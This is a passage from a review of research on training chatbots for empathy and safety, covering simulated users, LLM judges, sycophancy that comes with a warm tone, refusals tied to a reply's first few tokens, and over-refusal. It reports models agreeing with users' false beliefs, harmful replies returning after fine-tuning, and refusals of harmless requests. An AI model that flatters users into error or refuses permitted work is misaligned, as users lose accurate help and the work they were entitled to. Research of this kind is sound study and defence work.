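| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.1 | 46.5 | 42.5 | 44.2 |
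| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.6 | 53.1 | 43.4 | 44.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 31.9 | 65.0 | 32.1 | 32.0 |

The model improved a lot on RLVER's benchmark under every judge, so it did not just learn the quirks of one simulator. But it hardly improved on a different kind of test.

The reward also led the model to praise users and name their deeper feelings more often as training went on, while advice stayed rare. Praise may be the right response to a character whose hidden intention is to receive it. But praise might also improve the mood of a user who is about to lend their savings to an unreliable brother, and a reward based on mood would score that as a success. Separately, warmth may lead to factual errors.

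A more demanding simulated user did not fix this and made training harder. Wang, Ma and colleagues built one that hid more of its feelings and accepted 33.1% of the chatbot's approaches, compared with 52.4% for the standard simulator. A model trained with it without reasoning scored 19.8 on the standard benchmark. Models trained with the standard simulator did better even when the demanding one ran the test, and those with reasoning scored 59.6, compared with 44.7 for their counterparts trained with the demanding simulator. RL probably had too few good conversations to learn from, which is known as the cold-start problem.

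### When to comfort and when to advise

A person who has just received bad news may want comfort first and a plan later. RLVER gives every reply in a conversation the same reward, so its final score does not show which reply came at the wrong moment. Bo and colleagues designed their method, NeMo, to judge each reply by what the user needs at that point.

Their simulator keeps track of the user's mood and of how well the user understands the problem. It also sets a weight w between 0 and 1 for how much the user currently needs comfort. Following an old theory in psychology, the simulator assumes that people take in advice best when they are moderately agitated, and badly when they are very upset or very flat. Each simulated person has their own version of this curve. The reward for a reply is

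reward = w × gain in mood + (1 − w) × gain in understanding

Here is how two replies might score early in a conversation and later on:

| Reply | Gain in mood | Gain in understanding | Reward when w = 0.8 | Reward when w = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 10 | 2 | 8.4 | 4.0 |
| Advice | 2 | 10 | 3.6 | 8.0 |

When a reply improves one quantity but harms the other, NeMo weights the two equally so that a gain in the favoured one cannot hide the harm. To measure the gains, it resets the simulated person to the same state for each of four candidate replies and continues the conversation. Looking two turns ahead worked best, because one turn missed delayed effects and, with three, later replies obscured the effect of the candidate.

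The models in the next table all start from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The first two score columns come from simulated users, with different curves in the second. The last column gives the overall quality, from 1 to 5, of replies written for real counselling dialogues.

| Method | Simulated users | Users with other curves | Real dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 58.9 | 51.6 | 2.34 |
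| ESCot (supervised) | 56.5 | 41.4 | 2.64 |
| IntentionESC (supervised) | 57.5 | 42.4 | 2.74 |
| PPDPP (RL) | 60.8 | 53.8 | 2.26 |
| RLVER (RL) | 66.9 | 69.9 | 2.96 |
| NeMo after SFT only | 73.5 | 71.6 | 2.76 |
| NeMo after SFT and RL | 79.1 | 73.4 | 3.11 |

Bo and colleagues conclude that RL on the user's state beats supervised methods. In their main comparison, it beat the two supervised methods when the users were simulated. On real dialogues, however, both supervised methods beat PPDPP, which also used RL on emotional feedback.

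Results in the appendix weaken the conclusion further. NeMo's SFT stage, which comes before RL, scored higher on its own than RLVER on both sets of simulated users. It accounted for 14.6 of the 20.2 points NeMo gained on the first set and 20.0 of the 21.7 on the second.

### Better demonstrations

NeMo's SFT stage worked where the other supervised methods failed, probably because the model that wrote its demonstrations had access to each simulated person's hidden needs. The researchers let the starting model talk to these simulated people, had DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrite each reply using the hidden needs, and kept only the replies that the simulator judged to match them. In the care-home example, the information given to DeepSeek-V3.2 would have included which person felt relieved.

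This is imitation, but of examples that a judge had already approved, much like the filtered replies in Qin and Springenberg's argument that SFT on good examples approximates RL. DeepSeek-V3.2 also ran the simulator, so it may have written replies that matched its own preferences.

To teach empathy, training examples apparently also need to include varied people. When every simulated person had the same curve for taking in advice, the model trained with SFT scored 60.6, less than two points above the untrained model. When each person had a different curve, the same training procedure led to a score of 73.5. LIMA's developers had likewise credited varied prompts for some of their model's quality.

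Xie and colleagues improved demonstrations without a simulated user. GPT-4o wrote a reply to each situation in their dataset and then revised it, for example to show more understanding of the person's point of view. SFT trained Llama-3.1-8B on the first drafts and the revisions together. DPO then used further situations to teach the model to prefer the revision. The table gives the trained model's win rates against the original Llama over seven ways of asking for a revision:

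| Training | GPT-4o as judge | Gemini 2.0 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62–79% | 93–98% |
| SFT, then DPO | 71–93% | 96–99% |

In Xie and colleagues' experiment, both judges rated the replies as clearly more empathetic after SFT alone, which is the opposite of Tahir's result. The data may explain much of the difference. Xie and colleagues used short replies to single messages, while Tahir's model had to sustain a 25-turn session in a particular style of therapy. Neither experiment used people to judge the trained models.

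Preference training improved results further, but the size of the gain depends on the judge. With GPT-4o as judge, only one of the seven revision methods had a win rate above 90%. DPO also used extra examples and extra training, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of including a worse reply in training. The two judges' win rates for the SFT models differed by 16 to 33 points, which makes any single win rate hard to interpret.

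With Gemini as judge, the best small models beat GPT-4o, the model that produced their training replies. This is less surprising given that they were trained on GPT-4o's revised replies, while GPT-4o was judged on its first attempts. Human replies were a worse starting point for revision. When GPT-4o revised those instead of its own drafts, SFT won 56% to 75% of comparisons with GPT-4o as judge.

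### Learning to read people from stories

If the difficulty lies in understanding the user, developers could train that skill separately. Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to work out what others believe, want and feel. Researchers usually test it in models with short stories and multiple-choice questions, for example about where a character will look for an object that somebody has moved.

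Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on questions of this kind, using SFT for one copy and RL for another. Both copies got better at the story tests. The researchers then had them support simulated users with emotional problems, and scored the conversations on seven qualities. The table shows three of them and the overall average:

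| Training | Empathy | Safety | Ethics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.29 | 8.09 | 5.92 | 7.45 |
| SFT | 7.31 | 7.98 | 5.77 | 7.39 |
| RL | 7.38 | 7.97 | 5.52 | 7.39 |

Both methods lowered the overall score slightly, although empathy rose a little. The largest drop was in ethics, caused by RL. On a second set of counselling conversations, the overall scores barely changed. GPT-4o, a stronger model, improved from 7.36 to 7.47 after SFT on the same kind of material.

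This is weak evidence against either training method, because neither copy practised replying to anyone in distress. But it counts against the idea that a model that correctly answers questions about characters will also reply well to them. Prompting the untrained Llama to take the user's perspective raised its score to 7.53, more than either kind of training did, so Llama apparently already had some of this ability and could use it when prompted.

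### Simulated users and LLM judges

Most of these results depend, for good reasons, on language models playing the user, the judge or both. *TherapyGym* (Huang, Chbeir and colleagues, 2026) points out that tests with real patients require consent and protection in a crisis, and would repeatedly expose people to poor models. RL makes the problem worse because it needs many thousands of conversations with a chatbot that still performs poorly. A simulated patient can also start in exactly the same state for every model, which a real patient can't.

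*TherapyGym* provides the best evidence that training on simulated patients can teach skills that professionals recognise. The researchers used RL to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to deliver cognitive behavioural therapy. Their LLM judge scored sessions on a scale that clinics use to assess therapists, and subtracted points for unsafe behaviour such as ignoring a crisis. The average skill score, between 0 and 1, rose from 0.16 to 0.59 according to the judge and from 0.15 to 0.57 according to human experts. The experts' score for understanding the patient rose from 0.26 to 0.67, and their count of safety violations fell from 0.38 to 0.20.

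If the model had only learned to exploit the judge, the experts' ratings would probably not have followed the judge's so closely. The judge's scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.56 with those of licensed practitioners, where 1 would be full agreement. But human raters also disagree about therapy, and their reliability coefficient was 0.59 in the original study of the scale. The patients in the RL experiment were still simulated, so the experts were rating technique, and nobody could measure whether a patient got better.

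A simulator reflects its designers' assumptions about people. NeMo's simulator treats very upset people as unable to use advice, and a model trained on it learns to act accordingly. Bo and colleagues had four students check 100 of the simulator's steps. The students found them generally reasonable, but real people may still react differently.

Rankings can also change with the simulator. With NeMo's simulator, IntentionESC and RLVER scored almost the same on how well users understood their problem, at 59.2 and 59.8. With a simulator from another study, IntentionESC led by 46.0 to 38.7. A developer who tested with only one simulator could have drawn the wrong conclusion about whether the supervised method or RL was better.

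Huang, Han and colleagues found a similar gap between LLM judges and people. On RLVER's benchmark, all three LLM judges scored MICA, another model trained with RL, 18 to 32 points above RLVER. Then 15 annotators with backgrounds related to psychology picked the best of three replies to the same conversation, without knowing which model wrote each one. They chose MICA 23.9% of the time and RLVER 24.6%. They chose the third model, trained with the researchers' own method, CARE, the other 51.5% of the time. The annotators picked only a winner and saw one reply at a time from each model, so they might have missed an advantage MICA had across whole conversations. Still, readers may not notice a difference between two models that LLM judges score far apart.

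CARE's success may be partly due to its use of human preferences to train the judge, a separate model that writes a marking scheme for each turn. The scheme weighs understanding, validating feelings and helping the user move forward. SFT on 1,500 example schemes taught the judge their form but not when people want comfort, and it gave understanding the most weight at every stage of the conversation. After RL on 2,800 human choices between replies, it put validating feelings first in the early turns, and understanding overtook it at about turn eight. On new cases, its scheme favoured the reply that people preferred 59.4% of the time, up from 47.6% before RL.

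#### Tests with real users

Gong and colleagues also tested their models on 100 real people. Each participant chose a problem that mattered to them, such as a job crisis or academic pressure, and talked about it for three rounds. In every round, they ranked anonymous replies from the different versions of either Llama or GPT-4o, and the conversation continued from their favourite.

The participants had no consistent preference. Agreement between their rankings, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.004 for the Llama models and 0.015 for the GPT-4o models. The automatic scores had found differences, many of them statistically significant, but these were apparently too small for users to notice. Three rounds may also be too few to reveal a difference, and people wanted different things from the conversation.

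Preferences can be clearer when the training itself uses people's judgements, as in *PRISM-X*, but liking a conversation is different from benefiting from it.

Clinical trials measure the benefit more directly. Huang, Chbeir and colleagues cite a randomised trial of Therabot, a specialised therapy chatbot, which found significant improvements in symptoms of depression and anxiety. A trial of one chatbot can show that it helps people, but not which part of its training was responsible. To compare imitation with RL, researchers would have to assign real users at random to two versions of the same model and, weeks later, ask how they were doing.

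## Does copying a warm tone make a chatbot less accurate?

Training can make a chatbot sound more empathetic, but empathy scores do not measure whether its replies are true. Suppose a user writes that they feel down about everything and think the Earth is flat. A friend might comfort them and wait to correct them, but a chatbot trained on comforting replies might agree that the Earth is flat.

Two research groups have tested whether SFT on warmly worded replies makes a chatbot less accurate. Both used ShareGPT, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, and found that the fine-tuned models made more mistakes. The groups disagree about whether the warmth or the conversations themselves caused the extra mistakes.

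### Warm and cold rewrites

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 chatbot replies in 1,617 conversations to sound warmer while keeping the meaning and the facts. They checked 50 of the rewrites, then fine-tuned five models, ranging from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies.

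The models answered questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine in their own words, and GPT-4o marked the answers. Before fine-tuning, error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, depending on the task. The table shows how many percentage points higher the warm models' error rates were:

| Contents of the user's message | Extra errors |
|---|---|
| A question | 7.4 |
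| A question and admiration for the chatbot | 5.2 |
| A question and sadness | 11.9 |
| A question and a false belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| A question, an emotion and a false belief | 12.1 |

These estimates come from several statistical models, so small differences between rows mean little. Sadness clearly widened the gap, while anger and happiness had no significant effect on it.

*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), the preprint of the same study, gives examples of the warm models' replies. When asked whether vegetarian food in shops commonly contains hidden meat, a warm Llama model replied that it was glad the user had asked and that many such products can contain hidden meat.

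The researchers ruled out several other explanations. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before and did about as well on tests of mathematics and broad knowledge, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on knowledge. They wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length lowered the average effect only from 7.43 points to 6.99.

As their most important check, they trained three of the models, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o, on cold versions of the same replies. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, which suggests that the warm models lost accuracy because of the tone and not simply because they were fine-tuned on these conversations.

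One clear strength of the cold control is that GPT-4o wrote both sets of replies, making the cold ones by removing the warmth from the warm ones. But its instructions for the cold replies also asked it to be concise and direct, and directness may prevent mistakes. Llama-70b became slightly more accurate after cold training, so the gap between warm and cold models may reflect a benefit from the cold style as well as harm from the warm one. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the styles may differ in more than warmth. They also trained the cold GPT-4o with a lower learning rate than the warm one, which makes the comparison for that model less even.

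### The original tone as a control

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the study also needed a control with the tone left alone. They prepared 15,870 ShareGPT conversations and fine-tuned three models with about 8 billion parameters each. One copy of each model learned from warm rewrites and another from ChatGPT's original replies. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

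| Test | Llama, original tone | Llama, warm | Qwen, original tone | Qwen, warm | DeepSeek, original tone | DeepSeek, warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | −14 | +2 | +1 | −3 | −27 | −23 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | −9 | −9 | −9 | −6 | −3 | −2 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | −2 | −6 | −5 | −9 | −14 | −5 |
| MedQA (medicine) | −2 | −3 | −3 | −4 | −10 | −9 |

Fine-tuning on the original replies reduced accuracy about as much as fine-tuning on the warm ones, and in some cases far more. On the last three tests, which Ibrahim and colleagues had also used, the warm copies were on average 0.4 points more accurate than the copies trained on the original tone across all three models. For Llama and Qwen alone, the warm copies were 1.2 points less accurate. Both differences were small compared with the harm from fine-tuning on these conversations in either tone.

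Shi and colleagues blame a mismatch between the training data and the tests. ShareGPT conversations often have many turns, while the tests mostly use single short questions. This fits Gudibande and colleagues' finding that copying ChatGPT helped with factual questions only when the training examples were similar questions.

The mathematics results need more caution. The test required a bare number as the answer, and Llama got only 39% right before any fine-tuning. A long prompt asking for warmth raised this to 65%, perhaps because its detailed instructions helped the model organise its reasoning. A 14-point fall on such a test may therefore reflect how the model set out its answers more than a loss of mathematical ability. Ibrahim and colleagues had the models reason step by step on the same problems and found no comparable fall.

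### Examples matched to the tests

Shi and colleagues next built a set of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests, drawing partly on the benchmarks' own training questions. GPT-4o wrote two sets of replies, one warm throughout and one whose tone depended on the situation: direct for mathematics and logic, firm for users who were wrong, professional for medicine and safety, and warm for emotional support.

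Much of the accuracy loss disappeared with both sets. The warm Llama lost 1 point in mathematics and nothing on the other three tests in the table. DeepSeek, which had lost 23 points in mathematics after training on warm ShareGPT replies, now lost none.

This supports the mismatch explanation but does not prove it, because the matched set was less than a third the size of the ShareGPT set. The models may have kept more of their abilities because they received less fine-tuning. A fairer test would have compared the matched examples with 4,803 ShareGPT conversations.

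Warmth still seemed to matter for honesty. One test measures whether a model stands by what it otherwise treats as true when a prompt pushes it to assert something else. These are the scores, in per cent:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Warm throughout | Tone chosen by subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 50 | 27 | 42 |
| Qwen | 31 | 22 | 51 |
| DeepSeek | 68 | 55 | 62 |

Both versions learned from the same prompts, so a difference in subject matter cannot explain why the warm version did worse in all three models. Much of the gap may come from the firm replies to mistaken users. The test had only 125 questions, so the 7-point gap for DeepSeek is uncertain.

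Choosing the tone by subject also reduced sycophancy slightly. Llama sided with the user's stated opinion in 90.4% of cases, down from 96.3%, and the other two models also stayed above 90%. These figures are not comparable with Ibrahim's results on false beliefs, because many of the questions concerned politics or philosophy, where the user's opinion is not necessarily wrong.

Shi and colleagues also added sad, angry, happy or desperate sentences to the test questions. In contrast to Ibrahim's findings, this did not consistently hurt the warm models more than the originals. On general knowledge, the warm Llama lost 5 points and the original lost 4, while the warm DeepSeek lost 1 and the original lost 4. On a test of medical reasoning, the original Llama lost 14 points and the warm one only 4. The original sometimes directed emotional users to crisis services instead of answering their medical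 question.

### Why the controls may disagree

The two experiments differed in much more than their controls:

| | Ibrahim and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT conversations | 1,617, used twice | 15,870, used once |
| Size of the models | 8 billion parameters up to GPT-4o | About 8 billion parameters |
| Control | Cold rewrites | Original replies |
| Models given the control | The three largest | All three |
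| Format of the factual tests | Free answers | Multiple choice or exact match |

No model received both controls. Llama-3.1-8B appears in both studies, but Ibrahim and colleagues never trained a cold version of it. Llama-3.1-8B was also the only one of their models to lose general knowledge. Small models may deteriorate after almost any fine-tuning, which would make an added effect of warmth hard to detect. If so, both groups could be right about the models they tested.

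The amount of training may have had a similar effect. Shi's models processed about five times as many conversations, and their learning rate was twice that of Ibrahim's open models. Both differences give a model more opportunity to drift from what it learned before fine-tuning.

The test format could also hide an effect of warmth. A model that has to choose between A and B cannot soften an unwelcome answer or obscure it with reassurance. Even Ibrahim's warm models mostly kept their scores on a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Shi used multiple-choice questions to test misconceptions and medicine, and so may have missed the kind of error that Ibrahim found.

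The original replies are also an imperfect control. An early version of ChatGPT wrote them, and the later rewrite that added warmth could have fixed awkward or confusing passages too. Those fixes might have offset some of the harm from the warm tone.

Prompting provides separate evidence because it leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so it cannot create a mismatch in training data. When Ibrahim and colleagues instructed three of the original models to be warm, accuracy also tended to fall, though the drops were smaller and less consistent than after fine-tuning. The largest was 14 points, for Qwen-32b when users stated a false belief.

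Shi and colleagues tried a warmth prompt based on Ibrahim's and compared it with one that reserved warmth for emotional topics. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Prompt | Llama, misconceptions | Llama, medicine | GPT-4o-mini, misconceptions | GPT-4o-mini, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise and accurate | 74.3 | 55.0 | 82.0 | 75.6 |
| Warm everywhere | 57.9 | 42.6 | 80.9 | 73.2 |
| Warm only for emotional topics | 79.5 | 61.8 | 83.3 | 76.2 |

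Asking a model to be warm in every reply can therefore make it less accurate even without fine-tuning, although the effect was small for GPT-4o-mini. This weakens the claim that data mismatch fully explains the loss of accuracy after fine-tuning, but it doesn't measure how much of that loss comes from warmth.

To separate the causes, researchers could have one model rewrite the same conversations in warm, cold and neutral styles. They could then fine-tune small and large models on equal amounts of each, and test them with both free answers and multiple choice. If the conversations themselves lower accuracy, the neutral rewrites should lower it as much as the warm ones. If warmth is the cause, the warm rewrites should lower it more, especially in free answers to users with false beliefs. If models trained on the cold rewrites are more accurate than those trained on the neutral ones, directness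 has a benefit of its own.

### How accurate examples can teach agreement

Ibrahim and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to preserve the facts in its rewrites, so their warm models were probably not just copying errors. They suggest the cause may lie in human conversation, where people who want to seem kind often avoid contradicting each other. A model could learn this association in pretraining, and fine-tuning on warmth could then increase its effect on the model's answers.

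Suppose a model opens its reply warmly 10% of the time when a user states a false belief. It agrees with the user 40% of the time after a warm opening and 10% of the time after a plain one, so it agrees 13% of the time overall (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.1). SFT on warm replies then raises the share of warm openings to 90% and changes nothing else. The model now agrees 37% of the time, even though none of the training examples endorsed a false belief.

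The SFT loss cannot stop a chatbot from becoming less accurate as it learns a warm tone. Training makes the tone, length, vocabulary and factual content of the replies in the dataset more likely together, and the loss does not distinguish the tone, which is all the developers wanted, from the rest. If no user in the dataset is mistaken, a model that would kindly correct mistakes and one that would kindly agree with them can have exactly the same loss.

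Better examples can distinguish warmth from agreement. If the dataset includes kind corrections of mistaken users, a model that would agree with those users has a higher loss. Ibrahim and colleagues propose examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as skilled therapists' replies. The firm replies in Shi's matched set had a similar purpose, though they did not have to be warm.

Removing bad examples is less promising because a model can pick up sycophancy from replies that look harmless. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, the researchers fine-tuned Olmo 3 on only the better replies from its DPO pairs. Only 11 conversations, or 0.004% of the dataset, included a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model abandoning a right answer. SFT on these replies still made Olmo more sycophantic, though by less than half as much as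 DPO did.

In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee tried to remove specific habits from Olmo 3, including telling users that their feelings are valid. Fewer than 0.2% of the training examples combined "valid" with words such as "feelings" or "concern". Yet removing the 10% of examples that seemed most responsible for this habit did not reduce it. Training only on programming problems also produced the habit, though more weakly.

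Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned a set of assistant habits before SFT, and that training on some of them brings out the rest. They used a short training run on a small part of the data, so this remains a hypothesis. It would help explain how changing a model's tone can also change its other behaviour.

*Inoculate or reflect* describes another approach, called inoculation prompting. Developers explicitly ask for an unwanted trait in the training prompts, then leave that instruction out when people use the model. This can stop the trait from becoming the default. Neither warmth study tried it, and it might not help when the training examples never openly agree with a false belief.

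Rewarding empathy can cause similar problems. In a single reinforcement learning run by Shi and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model became better at counselling, but its scores for general knowledge and honesty each fell by about 6 points. Accuracy was a small part of the reward, but the judge scored it without correct answers to check against.

### Warmth and honesty in current models

The same tension appears in models that have also had RL. Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users* describes a test in which its models continued old conversations where earlier versions may have been sycophantic. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected course appropriately 37% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 10% of the time. Anthropic attributes the results to a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. It had trained Haiku to push back more, which sometimes felt excessive in testing, and had reduced this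 tendency in Opus.

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte et al., 2026), a newer benchmark, measures the two faults separately. A simulated user pressed each model over five messages, for instance to endorse a complaint that accused a colleague of missing a deadline on purpose. An LLM judge scored whether the model had yielded without good reason and whether it had acknowledged the user's feelings. In 94% of sycophancy cases, the failure came after the first reply, so single-question tests would miss most of them.

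The researchers compared the models' usual behaviour with two special prompts. One told the model to put accuracy first, and the other also asked for warmth in proportion to what the user had shared. These are the failure rates in per cent for two of the models:

| Prompt | Gemini 3.8 Flash, sycophantic | Gemini 3.8 Flash, cold or dismissive | GPT-6 Astra, sycophantic | GPT-6 Astra, cold or dismissive |
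|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.4 | 5.5 | 27.4 | 0.9 |
| Accuracy first | 7.4 | 41.8 | 3.1 | 15.5 |
| Accuracy and warmth | 24.9 | 0.9 | 8.2 | 0.9 or less |

A prompt that put accuracy first nearly eliminated sycophancy but made the models much colder, especially Gemini. A prompt that asked for both accuracy and warmth removed more than half of the sycophancy without making either model colder. Pulipaka and colleagues tuned this prompt against the benchmark's scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. Even so, the models could often acknowledge a user's feelings without giving in when told to do both.

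## Can imitation teach safety?

Users can forgive a chatbot for a dull reply or a clumsy attempt at sympathy, but a single reply that encourages a suicidal user or helps somebody hurt another person can do harm that thousands of good replies don't make up for. Safety therefore depends on rare events, which likelihood training handles badly.

### One reply in a thousand

Suppose 1 reply in 1,000 in a dataset is harmful. A model that fits the data perfectly will write harmful replies at the same rate, or about 1,000 in every million. If every reply carries the same risk, a 20-reply conversation has about a 2% chance (1 − 0.999²⁰) of containing at least one harmful reply.

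The loss hardly changes when a model is much more dangerous than its data. The table shows how far each model's average loss per reply is above the minimum, if the models differ in nothing else:

| Model's rate of harmful replies | Extra loss |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0014 |
| 1 in 1,000, as in the data | 0 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.0067 |

If a model gives harmful replies ten times as often as its data does, its loss rises by only 0.0067, whereas the three-token reply "I am busy" had a loss of 4.61 in the earlier example. A model ten times safer than its data is also penalised, like the kinder model in the example of the dog that died.

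Developers can remove harmful replies before training. If 1 in 1,000 replies is harmful, a filter that catches 95% of them would leave about 1 in 20,000. But deleting a bad reply to somebody in crisis doesn't give the model a good one to copy. Unlikelihood training can lower the probability of harmful replies, but somebody must first collect examples of them. Testers also need to read about 3,000 replies to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 1,000.

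### LaMDA and LIMA

A larger model predicts its data better, but this does little to make it safer if the data is unsafe. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) tested this in *LaMDA* on a family of Google chatbots. Crowdworkers held 8,000 conversations with a LaMDA model, some of them deliberately provocative, and other crowdworkers labelled each reply as safe or unsafe. The researchers then fine-tuned the model to predict these labels. When chatting, the model wrote several candidate replies, discarded those it rated unsafe and sent the best remaining one.

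These are the shares of safe replies to 1,458 provocative messages:

| Parameters | Pretraining only | With labels and filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 84.8% | 93.8% |
| 8 billion | 87.5% | 93.5% |
| 137 billion | 88.0% | 95.2% |

The smallest model trained with labels was safer than the largest trained without them. Thoppilan and colleagues attribute the small effect of model size to the pretraining text, which contains both safe and unsafe examples. The last column also includes training to look up facts, but the largest model had already reached 94.6% before that stage.

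LaMDA learned to predict safety labels with the ordinary likelihood loss, so likelihood training can teach a model to recognise unsafe replies. The model needed labelled examples of unsafe replies and a rule for discarding replies it rated unsafe. The researchers also used the model's ratings to select 800,000 turns of good dialogue for SFT, so the gain in safety did not come from filtering alone. Replies that people wrote to the same messages were still safer.

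Zhou and colleagues used demonstrations to train LIMA to respond safely. Of its 1,000 training examples, 13 paired a toxic or malicious request with a full or partial refusal and an explanation, which the researchers wrote themselves. The model then replied safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts (80%), including 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It refused to give a celebrity's address but did worse when the user only implied the malicious purpose. This is a surprisingly large effect for 13 examples, but with only 30 test prompts the true rate could be anywhere from about 61% to 92%, and even 92% would be far too low for a public chatbot.

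### Refusals that rest on their opening words

A model can learn to refuse by changing little more than the opening words of its replies. Qi, Panda and colleagues gave 330 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, which began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize" (*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, 2024). The corresponding base model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests, but only 2.1% when the researchers began its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot". The base model had learned from ordinary text that people who begin this way rarely go on to help.

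Safety training can look successful even if it changes only the first few tokens of a reply, and Qi and colleagues found that chat models differed from their base models mainly in those tokens. Suppose a model begins a harmful reply with probability 0.001 and, once it has begun, completes it with probability 0.9. The probability of the whole reply is 0.0009, which looks safe. If something later raises the probability of beginning the reply to 0.2, the probability of the whole reply rises to 0.18. It would rise to only 0.01 if training had also cut the probability of completing the reply to 0.05.

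SFT leaves this gap because people don't naturally write demonstrations that start to help with a crime and then refuse. RL can leave it too, because once a model nearly always opens with a refusal, it rarely begins a harmful reply and so gets little practice in stopping partway. The chat models in the study had received both kinds of training, so the weakness is not unique to imitation.

### Losing refusals to harmless training

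Companies often fine-tune a finished chatbot for a task of their own, and this can weaken its refusals even when the new examples are harmless. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models on three ordinary tasks. Before this, Llama-2 had given harmful replies to 1.5% of harmful requests and Google's Gemma to 1.8%. These are the rates afterwards:

| Task | Llama-2, ordinary SFT | Llama-2, constrained SFT | Gemma, ordinary SFT | Gemma, constrained SFT |
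|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising chats | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Writing database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 1.7% |

The damage varied greatly between models and tasks. Chat summaries contain nothing dangerous, but they never begin with "I cannot", and likelihood training lowers the probability of openings that the new examples don't use.

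The constrained method limits how far the first five tokens can move. It multiplies the usual update for each token by

2 / (1 + rᵝ)

where r is the token's current probability divided by its original one, and β sets the strength of the limit. Suppose a token has become four times as likely. With β at 2, the setting for the second to fifth tokens, its next update shrinks to 12% of normal size. With β at 0.1, the setting for later tokens, it stays at 93%. The model can therefore learn the task while its openings stay close to the original. The cost was small in most cases, but Llama-2's accuracy in mathematics reached only 37.4%, compared with 41.7% after ordinary SFT.

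Another remedy kept the SFT loss but changed the demonstrations. Qi and colleagues wrote 256 examples in which a reply starts to go wrong, then breaks off and refuses. They mixed these with the model's own replies to harmless requests. The model became much better at recovering from a bad start and lost less of its safety when later trained on harmless data, while its win rate in general chat fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. So imitation can teach recovery, but these examples were artificial and would not occur in ordinary conversation.

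Preference training can also affect later parts of a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a version that trains in stages, measuring how strongly each suppresses the words of an unsafe reply. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the average was 3.3 for standard DPO and 9.0 for the staged version. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that as a harmful reply gets longer, the model's internal activity differs more clearly from its activity during a harmless one. The difference is clearest when the researchers insert the markers that normally open the assistant's turn, which could allow a check for harm partway through a reply.

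### Unneeded refusals

A model that has learned to refuse dangerous questions may also refuse to explain how to kill a frozen program on a laptop. Developers therefore mix refusals with ordinary answers. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) gives the usual form of the SFT loss:

loss = α × loss on refusals of harmful requests + (1 − α) × loss on answers to harmless ones

A larger α puts more weight on safety and can make the model less useful. The right balance depends on how people weigh a missed danger against an unhelpful refusal, so the loss cannot determine it.

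Preference training does not reliably solve the problem. In *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model had an unneeded refusal rate of 47.6%, which rose to 69.2% after DPO for safety. Harmless fine-tuning then lowered it to 32.4%. This kind of fine-tuning can therefore remove unnecessary refusals as well as necessary ones.

In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a study of Hausa, adding DPO after SFT cut unneeded refusals to 11% while the model still refused every harmful request. But 94% to 95% of its refusals were badly written, whereas after SFT alone, 32% to 45% were of medium or high quality, depending on the data. The study concludes that the model learned how to refuse from SFT and when to refuse from DPO. DPO only has to make a refusal more probable than a harmful answer, and it can do that without keeping the Hausa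 fluent.

Training on refusals can also damage abilities unrelated to safety. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) fine-tuned a model only on refusals, once by changing all its parameters and once by training a small add-on called an adapter. Full training nearly eliminated harmful replies, but the model scored 45.2 on knowledge and 59.4 on mathematics. With the adapter, it scored 73.3 and 71.0, and its rates of harmful replies on three tests were between about 1% and 6%. Both methods used the same loss function, so part of the damage comes from how much of the model the training can change.

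### Refusals, reasoning and rewards compared

A demonstration can also include written reasoning about whether a request is acceptable, sometimes with reference to a safety policy. A model that copies the reasoning might handle cases that no demonstration covers. Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025), in *Beyond SFT*, tested three datasets of this kind on two reasoning models. They compared SFT with a preference method and with RL, which used the same prompts as the STAR-1 dataset. Higher scores are safer, and the maximum is 1:

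| Training | DeepSeek 7B, AttaQ | DeepSeek 7B, AIR-Bench | Qwen3-8B, AttaQ | Qwen3-8B, AIR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
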